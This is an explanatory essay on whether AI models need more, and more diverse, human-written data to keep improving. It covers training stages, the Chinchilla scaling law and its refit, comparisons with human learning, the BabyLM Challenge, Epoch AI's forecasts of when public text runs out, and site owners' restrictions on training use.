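# Does AI need more, and more diverse, human data to become more capable?

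## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model contains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions are good. People wrote most of the text used for training, including web pages, articles, books and computer code. The supply of human writing is limited, so researchers and companies have been debating whether AI needs more human data to keep improving, and whether that data must also be more diverse. They often argue about different claims, because "more", "diverse" and "improving" can each mean several things.

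### Where people's work enters the training

Training starts with pre-training, by far the largest stage. The model goes through a huge body of text one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, about 0.8 of an English word) and predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely next time. Researchers track progress by the loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. Scaling laws are formulas that predict this loss from the model's size and the amount of data. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

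The big companies disclose little about their training text. In the summary required by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI chose the largest size range for GPT-5.5, more than 10 trillion text tokens, and listed public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data (text that a model produced) and text from people, without giving proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every dataset behind a smaller, fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing spam, fragments, repetitive pages and everything not in English left about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made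 up 0.04%. The mix has no separate category for printed books, though some laboratories do collect them. Will DePue mentions Anthropic's book-scanning project in *A Stargate for Data*.

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens for this stage, and recent coding models use hundreds of billions, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that mid-training prepares the model for later learning by trial and error by instilling habits such as checking a result, backtracking, or splitting a problem into parts. By the Olmo team's own labels, about 58% of its mid-training tokens were synthetic. But two of the synthetic datasets are questions and answers that the team derived from text people wrote on Reddit and Wikipedia,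 so it will matter a good deal whether such data counts as human.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model usually starts by imitating example conversations. Paid annotators wrote many of the early ones, but *Priming Base Models* describes this material as mostly synthetic now. Preference judgements come next. In the usual method, described in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), annotators pick the better of two candidate answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then shifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) presents a post-training recipe with no new human annotation. It takes its prompts from an existing collection and its scores from an already public reward model.

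The remaining part is reinforcement learning on graded tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier (a test, program or grader) checks which attempts succeeded, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those. People supply many of the problems and answer keys, and some also correct the model's working. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who did this to help pay for a degree in mathematics and philosophy. He posed a question with a single final answer, found the first wrong line in the model's reasoning, wrote the correct step, and let the model continue. Reaching a clean solution typically took up to three or four corrections. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's questions paid $25, and a question that the model solved quickly paid nothing.

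### Four statements in one sentence

"AI needs more, and more diverse, human data" packs together at least four statements:

1. Quantity: further progress needs more human-made data.
2. Coverage: it needs data on more subjects, in more languages and for more kinds of task.
3. Viewpoints: it needs the outlook and working methods of more kinds of people.
4. Supply: it needs new human data to keep arriving, on top of the stock that exists.

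Any of these could be true while the others are false. Another ten trillion tokens of English web pages would add a lot of quantity but perhaps very little coverage. A company might cover insurance claims thoroughly by licensing one fairly small archive. Models might also have more than enough ordinary prose but still depend on a small, steady supply of hard new problems, in which case supply would matter and quantity would not.

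### Diverse in what respect?

"Diverse" is used loosely in this field. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. The word variously referred to weather, styles of dress, verbs, forms of conversation, ethnicity, and the backgrounds of the annotators. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for wanting diversity, and some makers assumed that a bigger dataset must be more varied. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes conflicting findings that arose because researchers were using different concepts of diversity. Some had reported a trade-off between variety among the people in a dataset and coverage of all the kinds of input a model might meet, while others had reported that the two go together.

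For language models, diversity of data can mean three different things. Diversity of subject is variety in what the text is about, so adding soil chemistry to a collection of film reviews increases it. Diversity of form is variety in how the text presents its content, including the language, genre and type of task. The same bread recipe could appear as a Swahili blog post, a chat between two bakers and a shopping list. Diversity of people is variety in who wrote or judged the material. Two surgeons from different medical traditions might describe the same operation, in English, in the same kind of report, and still reason about it differently.

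A dataset can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. The Olmo team sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, so they could control the mix of subjects closely, but they did not sort by format, and their filters kept only English. These kinds of breadth also tend to increase together. Adding Swahili text also adds the viewpoints of Swahili speakers, and probably subjects that English pages neglect, so a gain from adding languages is poor evidence that more diverse viewpoints help.

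### Three meanings of "more intelligent"

Most published measurements are of performance on known kinds of task, such as exam questions, programming problems and legal drafting. Scales for this kind of performance rank a system against people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, includes a scale whose top level, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of humans.

A rival approach is to judge a system by how quickly it learns something new. It goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise favors speed of learning over any checklist of skills. One reason, given in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), is that scores depend too heavily on the training data a developer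 can afford to supply. The closest measurable quantity to this speed of learning is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of data. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. The model's total is at least fifty thousand times larger, and about a million times larger at the upper end.

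The last meaning is producing results that no person has produced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof concerning the equations of fluid flow. This differs from scoring higher than any person on a task, which a pocket calculator can do at long division without producing new knowledge.

Whether more human data is needed can depend on which of these definitions is meant. Suppose a laboratory pays accountants to write out a million worked cases, and its next model does much better at accountancy. Human data has made the model more intelligent, if intelligence means performance on known tasks. Its speed of learning may not have changed, and needing a million cases isn't evidence that it learns quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's efficiency standard is hard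 to meet by adding training data. The cases contain what accountants already know, which might or might not help the model discover something better. The same paper also warns that a performance standard can be so loose that existing systems pass it trivially, and that the efficiency standard can shrink to skill at one family of abstract puzzles.

The main positions in the debate correspond fairly closely to these meanings. DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, is mostly talking about known tasks and calls data coverage the "binding constraint" on automating the economy. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, similarly traces the gaps in what models can do to gaps in their training data. Patel, a podcaster and essayist, is mostly talking about speed of learning. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks the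 deeper limit is how they learn. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, are mostly talking about going beyond human knowledge. They expect systems to learn mainly from their own experience, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people probably cannot yield superhuman ability in many important fields. Because these positions concern different meanings of "more capable", they could all be right.

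### Observations that would count for and against

If a model improves after training on extra human text, the text helped. To show that the model needed it, one also has to show that the alternatives would have failed or cost far too much. Those alternatives are repeating old text, using synthetic text, training against a verifier, or finding a better algorithm.

The cleanest test of the claim about quantity is to train several copies of a model with the same amount of computation, giving one copy fresh human text, another repeats of old text, and another synthetic text. If the copy with fresh text performs best, and its lead grows as the models get larger, that supports the claim. If successive models keep improving while their stock of human text stays fixed, that counts against it. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good data may prove fairly easy to overcome with data that systems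 generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. But a model trained without any human text can still depend on it indirectly. In distillation, for example, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which may itself have learned from trillions of tokens of human text. Human text that has been reformatted, such as a Reddit thread turned into flashcards, is also still human data. Anyone who claims to have managed without human data therefore has to count what went into the earlier models.

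An experimenter could test the claim about coverage by holding the number of tokens fixed and varying only the range of subjects, languages or tasks. The strongest evidence for the claim would be better scores on tasks unlike any of the added material. If adding a subject improves scores only on that subject, the results support only a weaker version of the claim, that a model needs data on everything it is supposed to do but gains nothing more from breadth. It would count against the claim if a model trained on a narrow mix beat one trained on a broad mix of equal size, even on tasks outside the narrow mix's specialty.

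DePue and von Werra point instead to a pattern in existing systems, which are strong at programming, where public data is plentiful, and weaker where the records are private or missing. This pattern fits the coverage claim, but programming also has automatic tests, which could also explain the strength. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher whose views appear in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, credits both the clear reward signals and the complete training data. Separating the two effects would require a field with plenty of text and no good verifier, such as literary criticism, or a newly invented formal game with perfect scoring and no human literature.

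IBM makes a sweeping claim about viewpoints, stating that all predictive models are more accurate when they incorporate diverse human intelligence and experience. A fair test would train models on two datasets with the same subjects, languages and number of tokens, one from a narrow group of people and one from a varied group, and then score the models on problems that have right answers. Higher scores from the varied group's data would support the claim, and repeated failures to find them would count against it. Two other outcomes could be mistaken for support. If the new contributors supply facts that nobody had written down before, the gain comes from broader coverage rather than varied viewpoints. The model may also come to suit the tastes or values of more users, which may be well worth having but is not higher intelligence in any of the senses above.

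Part of the supply claim is trivially true, since a model cannot learn about an election from text that predates it. Anthropic (2026) gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the period of web collection for Claude Opus 5, but the need for current facts would be enough to explain that. The more interesting claim is that models need new human data to become more able. One test would be to freeze all human contributions at some date, including tasks and judgements as well as text, while developers carried on with more computation and better methods. The claim would hold if progress in mathematics or programming then stalled, and fail if it continued. *Rufus-Air* offers slight evidence that progress would continue, but it relied on prompts and a reward model from before the freeze, so it shows that developers can reuse the existing stock, not that they can do so indefinitely. The pay rules that circe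 describes suggest a reason to doubt that they can. If a question is worthless once the model can solve it quickly, a fixed stock of questions loses value with every better model.

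## How does the amount of data limit what a model can learn?

Much of what researchers know about this comes from one set of experiments at Google's DeepMind laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the loss that each model reached:

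L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built to test their recommendations. The loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is higher when the model predicts the text less well. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

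### The formula, term by term

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, and the team estimated it at 1.69. After "She ordered a", for example, the next word could be "coffee" or "taxi", and no amount of training data can determine which. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small, with A at 406.4 and α at 0.34. B/D^β is the loss added when the model is trained on too little data, with B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes this last term as what "the data was too limited to teach".

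If the supply of text stops growing, D stops growing too, and a bigger model shrinks only the middle term. The loss then levels off at E + B/D^β, however much computation goes into training. Because the exponent β is small, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. This all assumes that the model sees each token once, since repeated text affects the loss differently.

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With a fixed budget of operations, using a bigger model therefore means training on fewer tokens.

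In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most extra computation into model size. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely did this, and by early 2022 several models with 175 to 530 billion parameters had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann's team found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model's parameters smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule and measured losses partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk, so their results understated how well shorter runs could do. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small,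 with under 100 million parameters.

To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as their earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.052 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.251, bringing its total loss to about 1.99. Chinchilla's smaller size adds more (0.083), but its limited data adds much less (0.163), bringing its total to about 1.94. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

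Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the rule of thumb. Its developers projected that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, which raised worries about the supply of text. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run deliberately train it on more tokens per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice for such models at around 2,000 tokens per parameter.

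The published constants were wrong, but the advice to use 20 tokens per parameter held up. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the color of each dot in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fit had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with how Chinchilla was trained and with the DeepMind team's two other methods. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β to 0.28 made the published formula fit even worse.

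| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Text needed to halve the data term | about 12 times as much | about 6.7 times as much |

These numbers are still rough. The standard error on the new B is 1,293, more than half of B's value. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite one study in which the ratio was lower for better data.

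### Can a bigger model make up for less text?

The formula gives a definite answer. Start with a compute-optimal model, for which no shift of the budget between size and text would lower the loss. Make it 1% larger and, to keep the computation the same, cut its text by 1%. The size term falls by about α percent of itself and the data term rises by about β percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel, so:

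αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the loss is any worse than it was at the start. The data term responds only weakly to the amount of text, so this leaves room to divide D by:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. The factor doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for any compute budget. If a compute-optimal model needed 1.4 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one would need about 165 billion to reach the same loss. Dwarkesh Patel gives the factor as "~10", which is close enough for his purpose. The re-fitted exponents give 7.1, which makes model size a slightly worse substitute for text. Most of the reduction in text comes from the first increases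 in model size. With the re-fitted constants, a model ten times larger needs 3.5 times less text, and one a hundred times larger needs 5.3 times less.

The figure of about 10 applies to compute-optimal models, not to every model in use. For an overtrained model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens, size limits performance far more than data does. An infinitely large model could match it with about 58 times less text by the original constants, or about 175 times less by the re-fitted ones. Neither number is reliable, because both apply the formula far outside the runs that produced it.

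The derivation also depends on adding the size and data terms. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two interact. On the full Farseer collection of training runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.47 against 1.48). Patel is right that different constants would not change the nature of his result, but a different formula might.

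### The comparison with people

Patel's figure of about 200 million tokens for a person assumes about 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, from birth to adulthood. A leading model's total is at least fifty thousand times larger. An infinitely large model would recover a factor of 7 to 10, leaving a gap in the thousands at the very least. The formula can also describe an infinitely large model that reads only the person's 200 million tokens. By either set of constants its loss would be about 3.7, which means that it would typically give the correct next token a probability of around one in forty. (This too is an extrapolation, since the smallest datasets in the DeepMind experiments had 5 billion tokens.)

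Comparing the total data used by people and models somewhat overstates how inefficiently models learn, because some of the extra text goes toward breadth. A leading model can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, and no adult has learned all the subjects it covers. Patel's narrower examples are better evidence. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of prior physical experience.

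One objection Patel considers is that evolution already did our pre-training, so a newborn starts far ahead of a network with random parameters. He replies that a trained network wouldn't fit in the human genome. The genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning, and that each person still does the actual training. The argument about space seems sound, but evolution could still have given us a large advantage, because a compact set of built-in biases can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Noam Chomsky proposed such biases for grammar. If Patel is right, people need less text than models because evolution gave them a better way to learn.

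He also replies that evolution can't explain why trained models need so many examples to learn new skills. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to produce examples for models already trained on most of the web. This reply is stronger, though models do learn some things quickly. Chinchilla correctly answered 16.6% of the questions in one trivia test with no examples in its prompt, and 31.5% with five. Five examples can hardly have taught it the facts, so they probably showed it what kind of answer to give, which is less than teaching it a new skill.

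Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, touch and do. Patel accepts that counting the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But he argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens. I put less weight on this argument than he does.

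No single sense can be essential, but a blind child still hears and touches things, and a deaf child still sees. Signing is also language, so a deaf child in a signing family may take in about as much language as any other child. The better reply is that even if a person takes in 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion has had a hundred times as much data.

The last objection is that models are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth one parameter, models might need to be only twenty times larger to learn as efficiently as people. But by the Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model made twenty times larger could perform as well with between a fifth and a quarter of the text, which closes little of the gap in efficiency. Patel concludes that people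 are on a different scaling curve.

### Models trained on a child's worth of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, gets closer to a like-for-like comparison. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. The third edition also capped the total number of words a model could process in training, counting repeats, so it could go through 100 million words at most ten times.

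*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports that some of these models came close to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, a grammar test. BLiMP presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. On GLUE, a set of tasks that test understanding of a text, every entry scored below both Llama and people. The organizers also gave an award to a study of conversational norms, such as being relevant and giving enough information, in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to teach a model much of grammar but much less about understanding texts or following conversational norms.

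Even the result on grammar should be discounted somewhat. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) notes that a child hears each sentence once, while a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words. Much of the text also differs from what children hear; speech to children made up only about 10% of the training data for the second edition's winner. The paper finds that models trained on realistic child-sized collections generally remain below human level on grammar tests, and that making the text more childlike has mixed effects.

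*Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry in the fourth edition's new multilingual track that ranked first at the time of submission, 11 points above the baseline. The entry's training dataset is small, but a large language model trained on vastly more text had summarized and translated it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much data a learner needs when it starts from nothing.

Changes in method have improved scores in these competitions. The most popular idea in the third edition was to arrange the text from easy to hard, but the best results came from new network designs and training objectives. Extra computation was not strongly related to scores in the two main text tracks. Results don't always improve from year to year, though. In the 100-million-word track, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 averaged by the best version of the previous year's winning design,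 which the organizers had retrained as a baseline.

Kim and colleagues studied the effect of method more directly. They put no limit on computation but used only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel's person takes in. With the usual recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because the larger model overfitted, learning the quirks of its small dataset instead of general patterns. The team then increased weight decay, a constant pull on the parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength. With this change, larger models did steadily better. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved results further. The team estimates that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match these methods in the limit of many very large models. In a separate test on mathematical text, the averaged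 models did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual recipe did with 73 billion.

A factor of five is far less than fifty thousand, but it came from fairly simple changes to the training recipe. The constants in the Chinchilla law therefore describe a particular way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves urged researchers to find methods with higher exponents. A law about intelligence in general would also have to apply to people, who evidently manage with far less text. The need for so much data comes from current methods, but developers who have only those methods still need the data.

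### Lower loss and new abilities

All of these formulas predict loss, which few people care about for its own sake. Loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text, and most tokens are routine. A model could learn to do long division perfectly and hardly change the average, because people rarely write out long division.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 collections used to compare them, but its gains on other tests were uneven. On a hard reading-comprehension test, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%, but on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the scores were 80.8% and 79.2%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. The two models produced about equally toxic text.

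Some abilities also appear only after a model has trained on enough text. In the third BabyLM Challenge, grammar scores rose with the amount of text, but the models' ability to form the past tense of invented verbs began to improve only after 10 to 50 million words. The organizers also looked into testing the models on some tasks by prompting alone, with no examples and no extra training. They concluded that models trained on so little data don't develop a robust ability to learn from the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for this kind of learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

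Loss is still a useful guide to a model's abilities on average. Kim and colleagues chose their methods purely to reduce loss, and their best set of models also beat their best conventional model by 9% on three standard question-answering tests. Someone who doubles a model's training text can predict the new loss fairly well, but will have to test whether the model also gets better at formal logic.

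## How much human text is there, and when could it run out?

Under the Chinchilla law, once the supply of new text stops growing, making a model bigger cannot reduce the loss below a certain level. The best-known forecast of when that might happen comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would use up the best text within a few years. In 2024 they replaced most of their method and forecast a later date. In the revised version, they estimate how much public text people have written and how fast training datasets are growing, then calculate the year in which the datasets would be as large as the supply of public text.

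### Counting the web

The team starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Google doesn't say how many pages it lists, so the team inferred the number from word frequencies. If one web page in a thousand contains the word "kettle", and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words, from common to rare, using their frequencies in a large collection of cleaned web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl, the archive most developers start from, has about 75 billion distinct addresses.

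Multiplying the number of pages by the average bytes of text per page and the number of tokens per byte gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. That is roughly 2,000 tokens per page.

The interval is wide because the search counts and the mix of languages are both uncertain. Google's programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one group that monitors languages online estimates that English makes up around 20% of the web. If that group is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times larger than the team's method suggests.

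It is also unclear whether this stock is growing. Google's index has fluctuated around the same size for a decade, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year. Villalobos and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may be limiting the size of its index to save money. Or Google and Common Crawl may both be missing growth outside the West.

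### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is advertising, boilerplate or gibberish, and the team assumes only 10 to 40% of it is good enough to train on. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

The Olmo 3 pipeline allows a rough check of Epoch's range. If 45% of Common Crawl's 75 billion addresses are in English, there are about 34 billion English pages. The Olmo team kept 9.7 billion documents, or 29%, after filtering and removing duplicates. The check is rough because the two counts cover different periods, but 29% falls within the range.

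Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team counts as multiplying the usable text by another two to five. With this included, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch's summary of the revision, gives a central estimate of 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Because the 300 trillion includes credit for repetition, the amount of distinct, usable text behind it is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens, though people often quote the larger figure as the amount of human text in existence.

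### The year the lines cross

The largest training datasets have been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The team's forecast gives equal weight to two projections. One extends this trend, and the other estimates how much text a compute-optimal model will need as computing budgets grow.

The formula for the second projection combines C = 6ND with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D/20 in place of N gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

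D = √(20C/6)

With a budget of 5 × 10^28 operations, the training dataset, D, is about 400 trillion tokens. The team expects training runs to reach that size, and datasets to match the stock of human text, in 2028 (80% interval: 2026 to 2032).

A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If that number grows 2.4 times a year, it will reach 400 trillion in just under four years, around the start of 2028.

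The 400 trillion tokens at the crossing and the 300 trillion in Epoch's summary are compatible, since both are rounded figures from an interval that spans a factor of ten. Growth in the stock could also account for the difference. At 7% a year, the rate in the 2022 version, 300 trillion tokens would become about 400 trillion in four years. The choice of figure has little effect on the crossing date, because demand growing at 2.4 times a year rises from 300 to 400 trillion in four months.

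The forecast depends little on how much text there is. If the stock were twice as large, training datasets would reach its size only nine or ten months later, and even a tenfold error would move the date by about two and a half years. The growth rate of the datasets matters far more. If they grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, they would reach the size of the stock in 2032.

Overtraining, which means using more text per parameter than is compute-optimal, would exhaust the stock sooner. A model overtrained fivefold has 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text as a compute-optimal model trained with the same computation. At the usual growth rate, that moves the date forward by about eleven months, to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining uses ten times as much text and would have exhausted the stock in 2025. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version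 had 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. Epoch also modeled how much overtraining would earn a developer the most, given that users want better answers but also lower prices. The most profitable amount ranged from almost none to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly users respond to quality and price, which leaves the date uncertain.

Progress wouldn't stop in the year of the crossing, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Epoch estimates that this could bring the same gains as up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. That roughly fits the sevenfold saving in text that an infinitely large model allows. Computation grows with the square of the text, so seven times the text corresponds to about fifty times the computation. But this approach would be inefficient, taking a hundred to a thousand times more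 computation to sustain three to six years of slowing progress before the loss leveled off.

### How the 2022 forecast went wrong

The first version of the forecast was much more alarming. Epoch's summary of it, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave median dates of early and mid-2024 for using up high-quality text, and 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text, depending on the projection.

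To decide what counted as high quality, the team looked at three well-regarded training datasets. About half of each was scraped web text, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, news and code. The team estimated how much text existed in digitized books, papers and public code, then assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of an ideal dataset. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. Because the total was scaled up from these sources, a larger supply of good web pages would not have raised it.

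Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the later date. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. They had also found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these corrections raise the old estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which is a little below the new central figure but within its interval.

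By Epoch's old definition of high-quality text, the stock did run out roughly on schedule. In 2024 the company Databricks reported training its DBRX model on 12 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Both developers had used text beyond what Epoch had counted as high quality. The revised forecast's cut of 10 to 40% is a similar weak point, because a better filter, or a way to clean up poor text, would enlarge the stock again. Even in 2022, Epoch staff thought a lack of data probably wouldn't significantly slow the growth of training by 2040. In a poll, they put the chance at about 20%.

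### Has demand followed the trend?

If the largest training dataset grew 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would reach 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 86 trillion in April 2026 and about 134 trillion in October 2026.

The first of these predictions was fairly accurate. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout, trained on about 40 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on about 36 trillion. Other developers of open models used much less data. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Olmo 3's final mix had 5.93 trillion. These smaller datasets don't count against the trend, which describes only the largest ones.

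A more serious problem is that Epoch's forecast is about text that people wrote, while the developers' totals include other data. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens contain some synthetic text, and Meta's 40 trillion include material from images and video. Epoch also counts each item once when it measures dataset size, as Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* explains, but a developer's published total may include repeats. So although total training tokens kept to the trend in 2025, the amount of human text probably grew more slowly.

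The figures for 2026 are harder to test because the developers of the largest models reveal little. OpenAI's figure of "more than 10 trillion" for GPT-5.5 could mean 11 trillion tokens or the entire stock. The makers of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra never published a figure, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations. But this assumes compute-optimal training, and an overtrained model using the same amount of compute would have used more tokens. Dwarkesh Patel's range for leading models, tens to hundreds of trillions, includes the predicted 134 trillion but is too wide to confirm it.

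### Text that developers may not use

Epoch's estimate covers public text, whether or not its owners allow developers to train on it. Many site owners now refuse, usually in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). The group found that in a single year, site owners fully restricted sources that supplied about 5% of the tokens in C4, a popular training dataset made from Common Crawl. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted 45% of the dataset.

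Even these losses are small compared with the growth in demand. Removing 5% of the stock brings the crossing forward by three weeks, and removing 45% by eight months. Which text developers lose matters more. News sites and active forums contain facts and problems that older archives lack, so the 28% is more worrying for the supply of new material than for the total quantity. Developers can also ignore a robots.txt file, since it is only a request.

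Legal and commercial restrictions make text more expensive, but not necessarily unavailable. Courts have so far restricted AI training less than many authors hoped. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but not build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Other judges may rule differently, but under this decision a developer can train on a book for the cost of buying and scanning a copy. Website owners can also sell access to their text, as Reddit has done with Google and OpenAI.

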